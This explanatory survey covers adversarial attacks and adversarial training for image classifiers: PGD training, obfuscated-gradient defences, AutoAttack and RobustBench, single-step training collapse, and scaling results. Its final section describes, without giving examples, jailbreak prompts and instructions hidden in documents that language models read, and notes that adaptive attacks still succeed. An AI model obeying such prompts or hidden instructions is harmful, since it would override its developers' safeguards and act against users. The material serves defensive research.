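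Even a fair comparison can miss much of the danger to a defended model if it gives attackers only undefended surrogates. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) describes a game in which the attacker chooses both the attack and whether to use a defended surrogate. Compared with the result for an attacker limited to undefended surrogates, the expected loss of accuracy was 3.73 times as large on CIFAR-10 (an increase of 12.58 percentage points) and 2.15 times as large on ImageNet (an increase of 4.22 points). The winners of the 2017 competition had already used defended surrogates.

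Liu and colleagues found that attack success grows with the logarithm of the number of surrogates. The pattern held for all seven target models, which included vision transformers and newer convolutional designs. With only a few surrogates, however, success varied widely depending on which ones the attacker picked. A ranking based on a single surrogate, as most of Wang and colleagues' ranking is, could therefore change with a different surrogate.

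## Madry et al. (2017): training against iterative attacks

Ensemble adversarial training kept the single-step attack but computed it on other networks. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, instead attacked the network being trained, using several gradient steps. Kurakin and colleagues had tried this on ImageNet without success, but it worked on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the trained networks kept much of their accuracy even when the attacker knew their parameters.

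### The attack inside the training loop

The min-max objective calls for the most harmful permitted change to every training image. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts at a random point within the budget and repeats

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α sign(∇L(θ, xₜ, y))).

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the projection clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. On CIFAR-10, the budget was 8 brightness levels and the attack took seven steps of 2 levels each. Suppose a pixel has an original value of 100 and starts at 105. If the gradient is positive at every step, the pixel moves to 107 and then to 109, which the projection clips to 108, where it stays. If the gradient changes sign along the way, the pixel reverses direction, which is impossible in FGSM because it takes only one step.

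A neural network's loss can have many peaks within the budget, and PGD might stop at a low one. To check, Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The runs ended about as far apart as random points would be, yet their final losses were nearly equal, with no outliers. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would find a much higher loss than PGD does, so a network that resists PGD should resist all such attacks.

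Madry et al. acknowledged that restarts can't rule out an isolated point with higher loss. Small differences in loss can also decide whether the predicted label changes. Their MNIST network's accuracy was 91.8 percent under one 100-step run of PGD and 89.3 percent when the attacker used 20 random starts.

### Using the gradient at the worst case

After the attack, the developer computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, treating the attacked image as fixed. This seems to leave something out, because changing the parameters also changes the best attack. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, shows that nothing is missing if the attack has found the true maximum. Write φ(θ) for the highest loss within the budget, and suppose that a single change δ* reaches it. Then

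∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y).

For example, suppose a classifier with one weight, w = 2, gives an input with one feature, x, the score wx. An input with x = 3 should get a high score, but an attacker who can shift x by 1 lowers it to 2, which reduces the score to 4. With x fixed at 2, raising w by 0.1 raises the score by 0.2. Recomputing the attack for the new w gives the same increase, because the worst score for any positive w is 2w. In more complicated models, the best attack may move slightly when the parameters change, but the loss is at its peak at the best attack, so a slight move hardly affects it.

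The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum, and neural networks trained with PGD meet neither assumption. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on observing that the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training. The need for an exact maximum also helps explain why single-step training fails. At a degenerate minimum, the FGSM change is far from the most harmful one, so the gradient computed with it is a poor guide to reducing the worst-case loss.

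### Network size and results

Kurakin and colleagues had suspected that iterative training needs larger networks. Mądry and colleagues tested this on MNIST, starting with a network whose two convolutional layers had 2 and 4 filters and repeatedly doubling its size. Small networks learned to classify ordinary digits, but when trained on PGD examples they gave every digit the same label. Larger networks learned from PGD examples, and their loss on attacked digits kept falling as their size increased. A robust classifier has to label every point in a box around each image correctly, which can require a much more complicated boundary than separating the images themselves.

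For CIFAR-10, they used a ResNet with layers ten times the usual width. The table gives the accuracy of the final networks.

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| White-box FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| Strongest white-box PGD | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| PGD examples from a separately trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

With ordinary training, the MNIST network was 99.2 percent accurate on unmodified digits and 6.4 percent accurate under FGSM. The CIFAR-10 network was 95.2 percent accurate on unmodified images with ordinary training, and adversarial training lowered that by about 8 points. On both datasets, PGD reduced accuracy more than FGSM did, and white-box PGD reduced it more than transferred PGD. These results showed no sign of the gradient masking that affected Kurakin's network.

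### Cost compared with transferred examples

With a seven-step attack, each image needs eight gradient computations per update, or 128 for a batch of 16. Ensemble adversarial training with two fixed networks and stored gradients needs an average of 18.7 for the same batch. Researchers now usually take ten steps on CIFAR-10, so an update takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

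The extra computation serves a more ambitious aim than that of ensemble adversarial training, which Tramèr and colleagues designed to resist attackers who do not know the model's parameters. Mądry and colleagues pointed out that PGD reliably fools networks trained that way. Training against the worst case should also protect against transferred attacks within the same perturbation limit. By 2020, another team had scaled iterative training to ImageNet, and Tramèr and colleagues wrote that it superseded their results and was the state of the art against attackers with or without knowledge of the parameters. But they also cited a 2018 study by Xiao and others in which a neural network generated attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 models, and ensemble-trained models often resisted these better than models trained on iterative attacks.

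### The test of nine defences

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine were supposed to resist white-box attacks, but none came with a proof that it did. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking that results from the design of the defence. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these completely and one partially.

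They found three sources of obfuscation and developed an attack for each:

- **Steps without a useful slope.** Rounding pixel values, for example, has a slope of zero almost everywhere. The attacker runs the defence normally but computes the gradient as if this step had left the image unchanged. The approximation is good enough because the step changes the image only a little.
- **Randomness.** If the defence alters each image at random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random alterations.
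- **Long chains of computation.** Gradients can vanish or explode when a defence processes an image through many repeated calculations. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of other variables, so that the gradient no longer has to pass through the chain.

Random resizing and padding, which had come second in the 2017 competition, fell to zero accuracy when tested on a network that had not been adversarially trained.

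The two defences that Athalye and colleagues found did not obfuscate gradients both used adversarial training. The CIFAR-10 defence of Mądry and colleagues kept 47 percent accuracy at a perturbation budget of about 8/255, in line with what they had reported. The other defence, cascade adversarial training, adds iterative examples made on an earlier network but uses only single-step examples made on the current one. It kept 15 percent accuracy at about half that budget, where PGD training kept over 70 percent. Athalye and colleagues left out ensemble adversarial training because its designers claimed only black-box robustness.

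They also listed warning signs, such as a single-step attack that beats an iterative one, or a random search that finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none. An attack should also succeed more often as the budget grows, and always once the budget is unlimited. Kurakin's network failed that check because it was more accurate under Step-LL at ε = 8 than at ε = 2. Mądry and colleagues had run all of these tests on their own defence.

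### Standard attacks and leaderboards

Many researchers had tested their defences with attacks that were too weak or badly tuned. In 2020, Croce and Hein released AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that testers don't have to tune. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), the four are FAB, Square Attack and two versions of PGD with different losses. FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the label, while Square Attack searches at random without using gradients. When Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models, accuracy was often more than 10 percentage points lower than originally reported.

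AutoAttack became the basis of RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack as still the standard tool there. Because a defence can be fitted to a fixed test, deliberately or not, RobustBench also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which a tester designs for one defence, and looks for the best known estimate of each model's robustness. The defence "Ensemble everything everywhere", for example, did well under AutoAttack but failed under an attack designed for it.

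### Single-step training after 2020

Researchers remained interested in single-step training because PGD requires more computation. Tramèr and colleagues' MNIST network, trained on R+FGSM, was only 18.0 percent accurate under PGD. But Wong and colleagues later showed that training on a similar attack could give robustness comparable to PGD training if the developer tuned the step sizes and stopped training early.

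Step sizes matter partly because they determine how much of the budget the training examples use. On ImageNet, R+FGSM's random step and gradient step were both ε/2, so they cancelled wherever they had opposite signs, leaving about half the pixels unchanged. A recent method by Pan takes the same random step, then a gradient step of ε, and clips the result to the budget. Each pixel ends up either ε or ε/2 away from its original value, always in the direction of the gradient's sign.

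Early stopping guarded against catastrophic overfitting, the sudden loss of robustness to iterative attacks. Pan tracked one such collapse by saving the network every 25 updates and found that most of the loss happened within about 75 updates. Over the 200 to 300 updates before that, the cosine similarity between the training attack's direction and PGD's fell from 0.79 to 0.32, which gave a short warning. The network tended to lose robustness first on the images it had classified by the narrowest margins, and a second network trained independently lost robustness on the images in a partly similar order.

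Pan's remedy uses a running average of the parameters, updated as

w̄ ← 0.9995w̄ + 0.0005w.

After each pass through the data, the algorithm measures accuracy under PGD on held-out images. If accuracy has fallen too far below its best value, it replaces the current parameters with the average. The method collapsed in half its CIFAR-10 runs without these resets and in none with them. Accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was 50.45 percent on CIFAR-10, the highest among single-step methods in the comparison. On CIFAR-100 it was 27.15 percent, slightly above that of iterative training, with roughly half the computation. A single-step attack can thus be enough to make the training examples, although this method still needs PGD to detect a collapse.

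The cause is less settled. If the collapse comes from random drift in the parameters, as Pan argues, averaging them should cancel out the drift. But this average mostly reflects the last few thousand updates, so it would also lag behind a drift in a constant direction. In 4 of 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs from an existing benchmark, the average collapsed as well, 6 to 24 passes through the data later. Resets also failed with plain FGSM training, where Pan concludes that the drift has a consistent direction. Random drift may therefore explain the collapse in only some methods.

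### Robustness to one kind of change

Robust accuracy, even when measured soundly, applies only to the changes that the test allowed. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network fell sharply when ε rose slightly above the 0.3 used in training. No classifier can withstand an ℓ∞ budget above 0.5 on MNIST, because the attacker can then turn every digit into the same grey square.

Tramèr and colleagues exceeded the budget differently, by rotating each digit 20 degrees before running an iterative attack with ε = 0.3. The network was more than 95 percent accurate on rotated digits without the attack and 65 percent accurate with it. When they also flipped five random pixels in each image, accuracy fell below 50 percent.

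The ordinary network that Tramèr and colleagues had protected by rounding pixels to black or white did about as well on both the standard test and the rotated digits. With ε = 0.3, only pixels that start between 0.2 and 0.8 can cross the halfway point, and they make up 6 percent of an average digit. After rounding, an attack can therefore change at most about 47 of an average digit's 784 pixels.

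The limit of 47 pixels holds for every attack within the budget, but an attack that chose its pixels better might cause more errors than Tramèr and colleagues' attack did. Photographs have many pixels of intermediate brightness, so rounding them would discard detail and let an attacker flip many more pixels.

Defended models look much weaker when they are tested against several kinds of change to the input. *Auto-ART* cites a benchmark of 16 models and nine attacks, each at 20 strengths, in which accuracy under the worst attack was lower than random guessing would give.

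### Robust accuracy in 2026

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from RobustBench with ordinary classifiers. On ImageNet, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) had reported a higher robust accuracy than that of the top model in Bunzel's comparison. The table shows the best results, all under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget.

| Dataset and budget | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary model, clean accuracy |
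|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | MeanSparse WideResNet-70-16 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | MeanSparse Swin-L | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.0% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ViT-g/14 (Wang, Li and colleagues) | 83.9% | 71.0% | 91.0% |

The ImageNet budget is about a quarter of the one Tramèr and colleagues used in 2017. RobustBench's newest model dates from 2024, so newer models may do better. The comparison with the best ordinary classifier also overstates how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, because the designs differ. Compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar design, the robust models were on average 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet.

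*MeanSparse* (2024) describes a way to modify a network after adversarial training by replacing values close to their average with the average itself before each activation function. This blocks small variations that an attacker might exploit. The gradient of the replacement is zero in that range, so part of the gain in robustness could come from gradient masking, although Square Attack does not use gradients.

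Most of the progress on CIFAR-10 came from more data and computation. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74 percent robust accuracy by training on 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times as many as the original training set contains. This took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. To predict what further scaling would achieve, they fitted the formula

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants, two of which (B and E) depend on the quality of the synthetic images. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, but E remains. Even with unlimited data of perfect quality, the formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90 percent.

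Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that human accuracy on the attacked images is also about 90 percent. In a small study, they found that the attack had changed roughly a tenth of the images so much that the original label no longer fitted. They calculated that matching human accuracy with current methods would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 leading AI chips.

On ImageNet, Wang, Li and colleagues beat the previous record by 11.4 points, using a very large vision transformer and about a billion images collected from the web. To limit computation, they used attacks of only two or three steps and showed the network 5.12 billion training samples at 84 by 84 pixels and only 45 million at higher resolutions, up to 336 by 336.

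### Adversarial training of language models

Developers also apply adversarial training to language models. An attacker may write a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it should refuse, or hide instructions in a document that the model will read. Developers collect such attacks, often using another model to search for them, and train the model to refuse the request or ignore the instructions. Some methods instead make small changes to the model's internal values during training, so the changes can be limited by a norm and found with gradient steps, as in PGD.

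Changes to a prompt have no natural limit equivalent to 8/255 per pixel. An attacker can rephrase a request, translate it or spread it over a long conversation, and no training set covers every possibility. In 2025 and 2026, adversarial training made many known attacks much less successful, sometimes reducing their success rate almost to zero on the developers' own tests. Testers who adapted their attacks to a particular defence still found prompts that worked, even against models trained to resist similar prompts.
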